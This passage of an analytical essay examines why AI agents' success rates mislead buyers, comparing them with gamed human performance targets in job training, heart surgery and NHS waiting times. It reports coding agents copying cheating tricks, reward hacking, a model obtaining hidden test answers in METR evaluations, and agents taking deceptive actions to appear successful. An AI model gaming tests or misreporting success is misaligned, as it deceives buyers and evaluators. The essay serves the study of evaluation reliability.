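where θ is the chance that an agent cheats successfully after seeing exactly one such program among its *k* examples, and *u* is its success rate when none of the examples cheat. The share grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. With five examples and θ at 10%, an agent that solves 40% of the problems has an R of 1.25, while one that solves 80% has an R of 0.625. Honest successes dilute the bad examples, so cheating spreads most easily on hard tasks. This matches what the researchers saw. Cheating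 generally faded along the chain when they used the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks it persisted in several chains and grew in some. In the growing chains, the copied programs also acquired more persuasive comments explaining why the trick was legitimate.

### Telling an agent about its score

An operator could also tell an agent that its rating has dropped, or that it will lose work if it fails. This would be an incentive for a person, who cares about the consequences, but Su argues that for a program it is only text. If two situations offer an agent the same possible actions and the same payoffs, the best action is the same in both. Su calls this result trivial but uses it as a test. An intervention can change an agent's behaviour by changing what the agent can do, what it gets, or what information it has. A sentence about a bonus changes only the agent's information.

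The sentence may still have an effect, since language models can respond to wording even when nothing real depends on it. Su cites earlier research in which emotional phrasing measurably changed language models' outputs, and a study in which assigning a model a persona didn't reliably improve its performance.

Su tested the question by running 60 office tasks under four conditions, for a total of 240 runs. The tasks were split evenly among calendar scheduling, table calculations, questions about documents and project planning, with 15 of each, and a program checked every answer. Half the runs used neutral instructions, and the other half added a message about competition and a bonus, including the words "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". Su tried each version of the instructions with two setups. One used a single small model and allowed one attempt. The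 other sent the more valuable tasks to a larger model with more computing time and allowed a second attempt after a failure.

The small model's success rate was 90.0% with neutral wording and 86.7% with the message about the bonus. If the wording had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 62% of the time (p = 0.62). In the other 120 runs, every task succeeded under both wordings.

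Although the experiment used two models, its main comparison therefore depends on one model and 120 runs. Most of these runs couldn't have shown an improvement either, because the small model already solved every table, document and planning task under neutral wording. It solved nine of the 15 scheduling tasks with neutral wording and eight with the bonus message. Su reports no failures in the other three groups, but the overall rate for the bonus message implies one more failure. If the two sets of 60 runs are treated as independent, the results are compatible with anything from a fall in the success rate of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 8. A large benefit from this message is therefore unlikely on tasks of this kind, but a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

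The experiment is even less informative about gaming. Only one of the 240 runs included a claim of success that the checker rejected. But the tasks were short and externally checked, and the agent had no control over how its results were recorded. Su notes that overclaiming is more likely to matter in longer jobs where the agent reports its own results.

The larger model and second attempt did raise success on the scheduling tasks to 100%. Su treats this as evidence that allocating resources works where words do not. However, the agent hadn't earned these resources through earlier results, because the system assigned them according to the value of the task. The improvement shows that better resources produce better results, and doesn't show that an agent will work harder to obtain them. (The same paper proposes a limit on gaming and a simulated incentive scheme, but this experiment tests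 neither.)

Information about results may matter more than talk of bonuses, because an agent can act on it. In some of Hu and colleagues' experiments, a coding agent received the test results after each failed attempt and could try again. With an ordinary planning agent's instructions, it almost never cheated after this feedback, and each of the 13 models tested used one of the three tricks on at most 1% of the problems.

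The results were different when the agent had already seen programs that cheated. GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, copied the settings-file trick in less than 1% of its first attempts. When its first attempt failed, it went on to cheat on 14.5% of tasks after seeing three examples and 24.9% after seeing ten. These tasks were probably harder than average, which may account for part of the increase. Still, telling the agent that it failed seems to have little effect on cheating unless it also has a trick available.

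More rounds of feedback also give an agent more chances to find a gap by trial and error. An appendix to *SpecBench* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly rewrote programs to improve a proxy measure of the task. The share of cases classed as reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The study counted any case in which the proxy improved but performance on the real task did not, so the figures include programs that happened to suit the proxy.

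### Operators who game on an agent's behalf

The multitask model applies most directly to operators, who earn money from a score and have limited time. Under SwarmScore, an operator below the cap who spends an hour getting one more transaction settled gains points and a larger advance on every later job. Spending that hour improving a report the buyer would have accepted anyway doesn't change the score. The operator may still do it out of pride or to keep the customer, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's workers do some work without a bonus.

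Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a case in which one person had the incentive and others did the measured work. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her geography pupils answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. The pupils' marks stopped measuring what they had learned, whether or not they knew or cared about her rating.

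An operator is in a similar position to this teacher. The operator writes the agent's instructions, chooses its tools and decides which jobs it takes. If a marketplace reuses its test questions, the operator can put the answers in the agent's memory. The operator can also instruct the agent to mark a job as complete whenever it has produced a file of the right type. To inflate the agent's usage, the operator can send it pointless work. The operator can do all of this even if the AI model didn't learn to cheat in training and doesn't respond to talk of bonuses.

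A buyer who tests only the underlying model can't tell whether an agent's score is inflated. Two operators can build agents on the same model, and only one of them may have given its agent the answers.

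## Choosing easy tasks to raise the success rate

An operator decides which tasks its agent accepts, and the mix of tasks can determine which of two agents has the higher success rate. Suppose agents A and B have each done 100 tasks.

| Agent | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 of 20 (95%) | 56 of 80 (70%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| B | 72 of 80 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |

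A is better at easy tasks and also better at hard ones, yet B's overall rate is nine points higher. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It can happen because an overall success rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = (share of easy tasks × rate on easy tasks) + (share of hard tasks × rate on hard tasks)

Most of A's tasks are hard, and most of B's are easy. If 56% of A's tasks had been easy, A would have matched B's 84%. A buyer with a hard job who sees only the overall rates will hire B and have a 60% chance of success instead of 70%. A longer record reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct for the mix of tasks. After 10,000 tasks in the same proportions, each agent's overall rate would be unchanged, and the buyer would be more confident in the wrong ranking.

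Neither operator needs to have done anything wrong. One company might run both agents and use a program that sends hard tasks to A because A is better at them. A's success rate then falls because its tasks are harder. If the company later drops the agent with the lower rate, it loses the better one.

### Keeping hard tasks out of the record

An operator can also change the mix of tasks on purpose. An agent that succeeds at 98% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones has a 79% success rate if it does equal numbers of each. At full volume, that rate is worth 790 SwarmScore points out of 1,000. If the operator replaces the hard tasks with easy ones, the score rises to 980. The agent moves from the Standard tier to the Elite tier, and its advance on a $1,000 job rises from $632 to $750. The agent has not improved, and a buyer who gives it a hard task still has a 60% chance of success.

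Dropping hard jobs only works if the operator has enough easy ones. An agent with exactly 100 sessions and 50 transactions, half of them hard, would fall to 490 points if its operator dropped the hard half without replacing it. An agent with twice as much work could drop the hard half and still reach 980. A marketplace that ranked agents by success rate alone would reward even an agent with little work for avoiding hard jobs.

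The success rate also depends on which jobs are counted. The sample code in Stone's draft counts a transaction only if its status is settled, disputed or refunded. It has no status for a job cancelled by mutual agreement, so such a job would apparently not count at all. Suppose an agent completes 79 of 100 paid jobs, and can tell before delivery that 16 of the other 21 are going badly. If it persuades those 16 buyers to cancel, its success rate rises from 79% to 94% (79 of 84 jobs), and its transaction points rise from 474 to 564. Dealwork records cancelled contracts alongside paid ones, which seems to make this harder to do.

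An agent can also raise its success rate by passing hard jobs to another agent. If the marketplace lists the second agent as the seller, any failure goes on the second agent's record.

An operator could also run an agent on the description of a posted job and accept the job only if the result looks good. Few human contractors would do whole jobs unpaid to see whether they could, but a failed attempt by an agent may cost very little. This may even suit the buyer, who is spared some failures. However, the success rate then reflects the operator's screening as well as the agent's skill, so a company that ran the same agent itself on every incoming task would see a lower rate.

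A penalty for abandoning jobs discourages some of this, but it can also discourage honesty. AbbaBaba deducts more points for an abandoned job than for a lost dispute. An agent that realizes halfway through a job that it can't finish will therefore lose fewer points by delivering bad work than by admitting the problem, even if the buyer is certain to dispute the work and win.

These are calculations from published rules, and Stone's draft gives no figures for how often operators pick easy tasks. People have worked under similar scores for decades, and researchers have measured how those workers chose their trainees and patients.

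### Job-training centres

The Job Training Partnership Act set up what was for years the US federal government's largest employment and training programme. From 1982, more than 600 local centres offered people on low incomes classroom training, subsidised work and help with job searches. The government judged the centres mainly on the share of trainees who had a job, either on leaving the programme or 13 weeks later, and on the average wage of those who had found work (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002, *The Performance of Performance Standards*). A centre that met its targets could receive as much as 20 to 30% on top of its regular budget, but it could not pay this money to staff as bonuses.

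These measures gave a centre credit for what its trainees went on to earn, whether or not the training had helped. Someone who would have found a job anyway counted as a full success. Critics worried about cream skimming, which Heckman and colleagues define as choosing people who help to meet short-run targets over those who would benefit most in the long run.

The evidence that centres did this is mixed. One study that Heckman and colleagues review used data on people who enrolled in Tennessee in 1987. It estimated that the share of trainees placed in jobs would have fallen from 70.7% to 61.6% if eligible people had joined at random. Staff did not cause all of that gap, because many eligible people never applied. Among people with fewer than ten years of schooling, a major reason was that they hadn't heard of the programme. But a study that followed people through each stage of joining at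 four centres found signs of selection at the last stage, where staff had the most influence. Accepted applicants were less likely to be enrolled if they were black, came from poorer families, had not finished high school or had not worked recently.

In Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers favoured applicants with low expected earnings, even though the targets encouraged the opposite, apparently because they wanted to help the people who needed it most. The centre in Cook County, Illinois, was more technocratic. It hired outside organisations to provide its training, tied their contracts to results, and set them much higher targets than the state had set for the centre. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Performance Standards and the Potential to Improve Government Performance*, report that frontline staff at an Illinois centre, probably the same one, did cream-skim.

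Two centres are too few to be sure, but the contrast suggests that targets affect selection more when they apply to the people who do the selecting. An agent's operator both chooses the jobs and collects the reward, and may lack any motive like the Texas caseworkers' wish to help.

### What selection cost the trainees

Cream skimming did less harm to the programme's overall results than its critics feared. At 16 centres, researchers randomly divided accepted applicants into a group allowed to have training and a group barred from it for 18 months. Because such an experiment cannot show what the same person would have earned both with and without training, Heckman and colleagues assumed that training did not change how people ranked by earnings, and compared the two groups at each rank.

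Among adult women, the bottom fifth earned nothing over the 18 months with or without training. From there up to the 90th percentile, training raised earnings by a roughly constant amount. A centre that picked people with better earnings prospects within this range would have made little difference to the programme's overall benefit. Heckman and colleagues conclude that cream skimming had only small effects on efficiency in either direction, so objections to it have to rest on fairness. This conclusion depends on most trainees benefiting by similar amounts. The benefit may not be similar across tasks for AI agents, because some hard tasks are worth far more to a buyer than the easy ones that replace them.

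The targets were poor measures of what a centre had achieved. Heckman and colleagues sorted the people in the experiment into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, education and previous employment, and checked whether the subgroups that did well on the official measures also gained most from training. The relationships were weak, and many were negative. In one comparison, differences in hourly wage on leaving the programme accounted for only about 3% of the variation in earnings gains over 18 months. An agent's success rate has a similar weakness, because it includes tasks that the buyer could have done just as well with an ordinary program.

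Centres could also influence the figures after choosing their trainees. Suppose a trainee finished a course in May without a job and found one in July. Under a measure of employment on leaving, the trainee would count as a failure if the centre closed the case in May, but as a success if it waited until July. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) examined whether reporting outcomes strategically to increase awards was only a matter of bookkeeping or also took time away from useful work. They found that it harmed the organisation's real goal. An operator who leaves a failing job open until the agent has reached a higher tier would be doing something similar.

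The pressure on selection seems to have continued after the programme ended. In their 2011 overview, Heckman and colleagues cite a 2002 report on its successor by the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. The office concluded that the need to meet targets "may be the driving factor in deciding who receives" services locally.

### Report cards for heart surgery

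Selection can do more damage when the people turned away have the most to lose. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both hospital and surgeon rates late that year. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient may notice risks that the adjustment leaves out. In one survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons said that because of the report cards they accepted only healthier candidates for the operation.

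Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, measured the effects of the report cards with records from Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania between 1987 and 1994 with changes in other states. They studied nearly a million patients who had bypass surgery and a second group of about 1.8 million admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had the operation. Surgeons can often decline to perform a bypass, but a heart attack is an emergency, so the report cards were unlikely to affect who was in the heart attack group.

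Dranove and colleagues measured illness by what hospitals had spent on each patient in the previous year. Among bypass patients in the two states, this spending fell by roughly 4 to 5% relative to other states, but among heart attack patients it did not fall. Surgeons also performed more bypasses on heart attack patients, but the increase was limited to those who had not been in hospital the year before.

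Among sicker heart attack patients, the rate of return to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points relative to the change among healthier patients, and the rate of return with another heart attack rose by about 0.5 points. One version of the analysis also found more deaths among the sicker patients, but another did not. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had made patients worse off, at least in the short run.

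The published death rates would have made care look better. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had bypass surgery, they found that deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. Earlier researchers had found a similar improvement in New York and credited it to better care. Dranove and colleagues attributed it to the selection of healthier patients for surgery, which raised the success rate even as outcomes for the sickest patients got worse.

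Some evidence suggests that report cards also had benefits. Studies of New York found that poorly rated hospitals changed how they treated patients and that highly rated ones gained market share, both of which could have saved lives. Healthcare Economist's post *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) cites a 2012 study by Chen and Meinecke as finding that public report cards led to better quality as well as to patient selection. But the post attributes the same finding to Dranove and colleagues, who concluded that patients were worse off, so its summary is weak evidence. Dranove and colleagues also urge caution about their own result. Their data cover at most the first four years of the report cards, and they think the long-run benefits could be large, as some surgeons improve their skills and others stop performing the operation.

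They also explain why weaker surgeons may have more reason to be selective. If skill matters most with very sick patients, a mediocre surgeon who treats only healthy ones will have results almost as good as the best surgeon's. Agents A and B show the same pattern, with a gap of 5 points on easy tasks and 10 points on hard ones, so B's operator can hide half of the difference by sticking to easy tasks.

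### When an agent should decline a task

Turning work away can be the right thing to do. Dranove and colleagues found that after the report cards appeared, heart attack patients in the two states were sorted more by severity of illness, and more of the severe cases went to teaching hospitals. They treat this as a benefit because they assume teaching hospitals are better at treating such patients.

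Agents can also benefit buyers by specialising. Suppose buyers have 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and A and B can each do 100 tasks at the success rates given above.

| Who does what | Expected successes | A's success rate | B's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does the hard tasks, B the easy ones | 160 | 70% | 90% |
| Each does half of both | 157.5 | 82.5% | 75% |
| A does the easy tasks, B the hard ones | 155 | 95% | 60% |

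Buyers as a group do best when B declines every hard task and A takes them all. This also gives A, the better agent, its lowest success rate. If pay and future work depend on that rate, A's operator will want the easy tasks, which is the worst arrangement for the buyers. Choosing tasks to raise an agent's score can therefore conflict with assigning it the tasks that best suit its skill.

Whether B is right to decline hard tasks depends on what happens to them afterwards. If A does the 100 hard tasks, 70 succeed instead of the 60 that would have succeeded with B. If nobody does them, the buyers lose those 60 successes. B's record is the same in both cases.

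Whether an agent should decline a task depends partly on how much damage a failure would do. If a task is worth $100 when it succeeds and does $300 of damage when it fails, an agent with a 60% chance of success will on average leave the buyer $60 worse off, before counting its fee. It should decline even if no other agent is available. The buyer would break even on average if a failure did $150 of damage. If a failure does only $100 of damage, the buyer gains $20 on average from letting the agent try, so an agent that declines may be protecting its score.

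To tell these apart, a buyer would need to know which jobs the agent turned down as well as which it completed. Dranove and colleagues similarly suggest reporting hospital results for everyone with a given illness, not only for those who had an elective operation. For an agent, the nearest equivalent would be the share of all jobs offered to it that it completed successfully. The agent that persuaded 16 buyers to cancel would then show 79 successes in 100 jobs again, not 79 in 84. But a translation agent that rightly refused many requests for legal advice would also get a low figure, so the buyer would still need to check which jobs it refused.

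## Tasks counted as done that are not

Even an agent that accepts every job can have a misleading success rate, because the rate counts the tasks that a checker accepted. The checker may be a test suite, a judging model, a customer or a reviewer, and it can pass failed work or reject good work. If *p* is the share of tasks on which the agent really succeeds, *a* is the share of failures the checker passes, and *b* is the share of real successes it rejects, then

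recorded success rate = *p* × (1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*) × *a*

Suppose a checker passes 20% of failures and rejects 10% of successes. An agent that succeeds on 60% of its tasks will have a recorded success rate of 62%, which is close to the true rate, but about one in eight of those recorded successes is false. An agent that succeeds on 20% will have a recorded rate of 34%, and nearly half of those successes are false. The checker's errors raise the weaker agent's rate more, shrinking the gap between the two agents from 40 points to 28.

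An operator can raise the recorded rate by improving the agent's work, which raises *p*. But the rate also rises if the agent gets better at producing failures that the checker misses, which raises *a*. Training and selection can both cause this, and an operator can't tell from the recorded rate alone whether *p* or *a* has risen.

### Code that passes its tests

In software projects, automated tests often check a proposed change, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, also reads it and decides whether to merge it into the program. Published scores for coding agents usually rely on tests alone. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects, an agent reads a description of a problem and changes the program, and the task counts as solved if the tests pass.

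In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would merge such work. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes) written by OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude, on 95 of the 500 problems. METR didn't tell the maintainers which requests came from AI. It removed stray debugging files and asked the maintainers not to object to changes without new tests, so the review was lenient in these respects.

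Reviewers' decisions vary, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than their test pass rate. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and that the maintainers would have merged about 23% of the attempts, or 33% after the adjustment.

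The 68% is based on only 47 human changes, and METR's margins of error don't account for the resulting uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval for it runs from roughly 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. Even a 16-point gap is large for a buyer who took the test results at face value.

The maintainers rejected some passing work because it didn't solve the problem, had bugs or broke other parts of the program, and some because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had far more work accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where its passing work failed at the main job. Claude 4 Opus had hardly any more accepted than 3.7, but many of its attempts fell short only on code quality, whereas earlier models' attempts had failed the tests. GPT-5's code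 quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

Small objections don't seem to account for the gap. METR repeated the analysis with a lower bar, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being ready to merge. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the models' scores were still about half their test scores.

An agent can get credit for an unfinished task without cheating. It can try to fix a fault, stop when its change seems to work, and pass every test that covers the fault. But the maintainer also looks at things the tests don't cover, such as whether the next person will be able to understand the code.

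The models in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after review, so METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. It thinks better instructions could probably fix many of the quality problems. The study covers part of one benchmark with one setup, and the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. The gap varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

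The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and METR notes that later models might give different results. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from tests, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release. The study is therefore good evidence that agents can pass tests much more often than they produce acceptable work, but it doesn't reliably show how large the gap is for an agent on sale now.

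### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR often summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. In the merge study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant getting the maintainers' approval. These figures are rough because SWE-bench tasks do not vary much in length.

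In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its own set of software tasks. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same standard setup. It counts a model as cheating when the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In some runs, the model obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem as intended.

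| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A modest number of disputed tasks can have such a large effect because the curve extends well beyond the lengths of the tasks METR has. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of ten-hour tasks, so its time horizon is ten hours. If cheating on another fifth of the ten-hour tasks is counted as success, its rate on them rises to 70%. A logistic curve, the kind METR uses, would then reach 50% at about 370 hours, though the model's average success rate over the two lengths would rise only from 65% to 75%.

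Leaving out the disputed runs can skew the results, and it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. An operator distorts a success rate in a similar way by persuading buyers to cancel failing jobs.

For a buyer, counting these runs as failures makes the most sense, since an agent that gets hold of the answer has not done the work. But this may underestimate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks if the shortcut had not been there. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, METR believed the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

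Counting cheating as failure also works only if someone detects the cheating. METR looked for it, whereas an ordinary marketplace checker would probably have recorded many of the same runs as successes. METR was somewhat reassured that the misconduct was fairly easy to see, but wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post, though METR says their review did not change any conclusions.

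Models other than GPT-5.6 Sol also behave like this. For a wider risk assessment, METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with incidents that the companies had reported. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents that faced hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to. This collection of incidents suggests that false successes are most likely on hard tasks, which are often the most expensive for a buyer to check, but it can't establish how often false successes occur in ordinary paid work.

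### Judging models and faulty tests

Much of the work people give to agents has no test suite, so companies often ask a second language model to read the record of a task and decide whether the agent succeeded. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) examined how often such a judge passes failed work. In one of its settings, an agent handles simulated requests from customers of a shop or an airline, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. An agent may confirm the customer's identity, explain its plan and sign off politely even though the booking never went through. A judge that relies mainly on the conversation will pass the failed task.

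With generic instructions, the judge marked 17.3% of failed attempts as successes. At that rate, an agent that failed every task would have a recorded success rate of 17.3%. After Quinn and colleagues refined the instructions using examples with known outcomes, the share fell to 11.5%. However, the two sets of instructions led to different verdicts on only three attempts, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.25). The same small model did both the work and the judging, so stronger judges may make fewer of these errors.

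Quinn and colleagues argue that marking a failed task as a success is worse than marking a successful task as a failure, because the first error puts a broken agent into use and the second only requires a retry. This is reasonable for a company testing its own agent. But in a marketplace, an honest operator whose work is wrongly rejected can lose its fee and perhaps its next job.

Tests can make this second error often. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public coding tasks. OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which it had found to be badly flawed. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review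 of the same flagged tasks, five software engineers found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Some of the tests required details missing from the instructions, so they rejected working code. Others covered too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work could pass. The engineers named inadequate coverage as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

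The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these passes may be incomplete work that the tests failed to catch. In other cases the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it from training.

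A checker that rejects good work can also make cheating more likely to spread. In Hu and colleagues' formula, cheating grows when *R* is above 1, and a lower honest pass rate raises *R*. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying a trick, an agent with an honest pass rate of 60% has an *R* of 0.83. If overly strict tests reject a quarter of its correct work, its pass rate falls to 45% and *R* rises to 1.11, assuming the trick still works as well as before. Stricter tests can therefore reduce or increase cheating, depending on whether they block tricks or honest solutions.

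### Customers who leave without complaining

Customer service often relies on customers to check whether the agent solved their problem, but many don't report whether it did. *Fin AI Agent outcomes* (Sher) explains how the software company Intercom handles this when it charges for Fin, an AI agent that answers questions from other businesses' customers. Those businesses pay $0.99 for each resolution. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer indicates that the answer helped, and "assumed" if the customer leaves after an answer without asking for anything more.

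| How the conversation ends | Resolution? | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Customer says the answer helped | Yes, confirmed | $0.99 |
| Customer leaves after an answer | Yes, assumed | $0.99 |
| Customer leaves after Fin asks a clarifying question | No | None |
| Customer asks for a person and Fin hands over | No | None |
| Customer asks for a person, then goes silent when Fin is set to collect more information | Yes | $0.99 |

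According to Sher, if a customer is frustrated with Fin's answer and just leaves, the business pays unless Fin noticed the frustration and passed the customer to a person. Intercom removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. The rule doesn't mention customers who telephone or start a new conversation instead.

One argument for counting silence as success is that many people close the chat window once they have their answer, so counting only confirmed resolutions would give too low a number. Charging per resolution also means the business doesn't pay when Fin can't help and hands the customer over.

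Fin's recorded resolution rate can be much higher than its real one. Suppose that out of 1,000 customers, 300 say the answer helped, 400 leave after an answer without saying whether it helped, and 300 ask for a person and get one. The recorded rate is 70% and the business pays $693. The real rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If half of the 400 silent customers gave up, it is 50%, and $198 of the bill is for problems that Fin did not solve.

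The billing rules also reward guessing over asking. When a request is ambiguous, Fin could ask what the customer means or answer the likeliest version. Intercom earns $0.99 if the customer leaves after a wrong answer, but nothing if the customer leaves after a question. Tuning an agent only to raise its resolution rate could therefore make it ask too few questions. This is an inference from the billing rules, not an observation of Fin. But in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an Intercom executive says that "the entire company is now focused on driving resolution rates". The executive argues that Intercom wins only if its users win, but this is true only to the extent that a resolution means someone got help.

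Intercom's marketing describes a stricter standard than its billing rules. Fin's *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation* concedes that it is a "legitimate concern" if a vendor counts abandonment as success, but claims that Fin counts only "genuine, positive resolutions where the customer's issue was confirmed solved". Under Sher's rules, a conversation also counts as resolved when the customer silently gives up after an answer.

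The payments company Klarna expanded AI customer service because its figures were good, then partly changed course. Klarna (2024) announced that its assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said this was equal to the work of 700 full-time agents. It also claimed that customers were as satisfied as with human staff, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that errands took customers under 2 minutes instead of 11. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profits that year.

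Klarna stopped hiring for more than a year while it concentrated on AI, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). In February 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, still said that AI could already do every job that people do. By May he had concluded that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality", Fortune (2025) reported. Klarna began hiring freelance customer service agents but otherwise kept its policy of not replacing employees who left. Siemiatkowski also said that customers should always be able to reach a person, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

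The 2024 figures may still have been accurate. Siemiatkowski blamed the weight Klarna had given to cost, not a faulty count. But most of the figures are weak evidence of whether customers got the help they needed. The number of conversations measures only task volume, and the shorter times could be partly due to the assistant getting easier errands. The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence, because people tend to come back when an answer doesn't work, although customers who have given up don't come back either.

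### Waiting times in English hospitals

The English National Health Service (NHS) offers better evidence on how much of an improvement in a score is real, because researchers could compare its official figures with other records. From 2001 the government published a rating of zero to three stars for each NHS trust, an organisation that runs services such as hospitals or ambulances. The rating depended heavily on a few targets, many of them for waiting times. Chief executives of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs. Trusts with three stars became eligible for less inspection under a policy called "earned autonomy".

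Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, report that the official share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which did not use star ratings, the shares waiting that long were 10%, 16% and 22%.

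Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Investigators found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" slower response times to less than eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until the emergency department was confident of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds, or cancelled operations while the government was measuring waiting times. National auditors found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.

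The most serious harm occurred when an eye department met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

In 2004–05, trusts reported that 96% of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they were. Some of the difference may come from patients misremembering how long they waited. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their figures, but nobody had audited the figures systematically.

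Bevan and Hood point out that when a trust reports meeting its targets, the government can't tell how it did so. The trust may be doing well at everything, neglecting work that nobody measures, meeting the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or missing the target and hiding this. A buyer who sees a 95% success rate for an agent can't tell which of these has happened either.

Still, Bevan and Hood write in a shorter article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006), that nobody would want to go back to the waiting times from before the targets. They note that spot checks by one national auditor had found errors, but not enough to make the overall trends unreliable. Bevan had helped develop the star ratings, so he was not a neutral observer, though both articles also document the ratings' failures at length.

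Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) later found stronger evidence of a real benefit in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, which used a bunching method to study the four-hour target. If the target affects behaviour, unusually many patients will leave the emergency department just before four hours. Researchers can estimate the target's effect by comparing this bunch with the smoother pattern they would expect without the target. Bevan and Hood had listed the same peak among the signs of gaming.

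Gruber and colleagues found that the target shortened the time affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes. It also distorted doctors' decisions, leading them to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them to hospital. Yet mortality fell by 14%. Falsely recorded times alone would not have reduced deaths, so at least part of the improvement in waiting times must have been real.

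The reason mortality fell is less certain. Gruber and colleagues think shorter waits saved lives, because mortality fell most in the groups of patients whose waits fell most, not in those whose admissions rose most. This comparison is not causal, according to a VoxEU column about the research. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) supports their explanation with later English data, in which waits well beyond four hours raised mortality among patients who were then admitted. A study of 16 Australian hospitals found that a similar four-hour rule reduced overcrowding, but its effect on deaths within 30 days remained unsettled, according to Open Forum.

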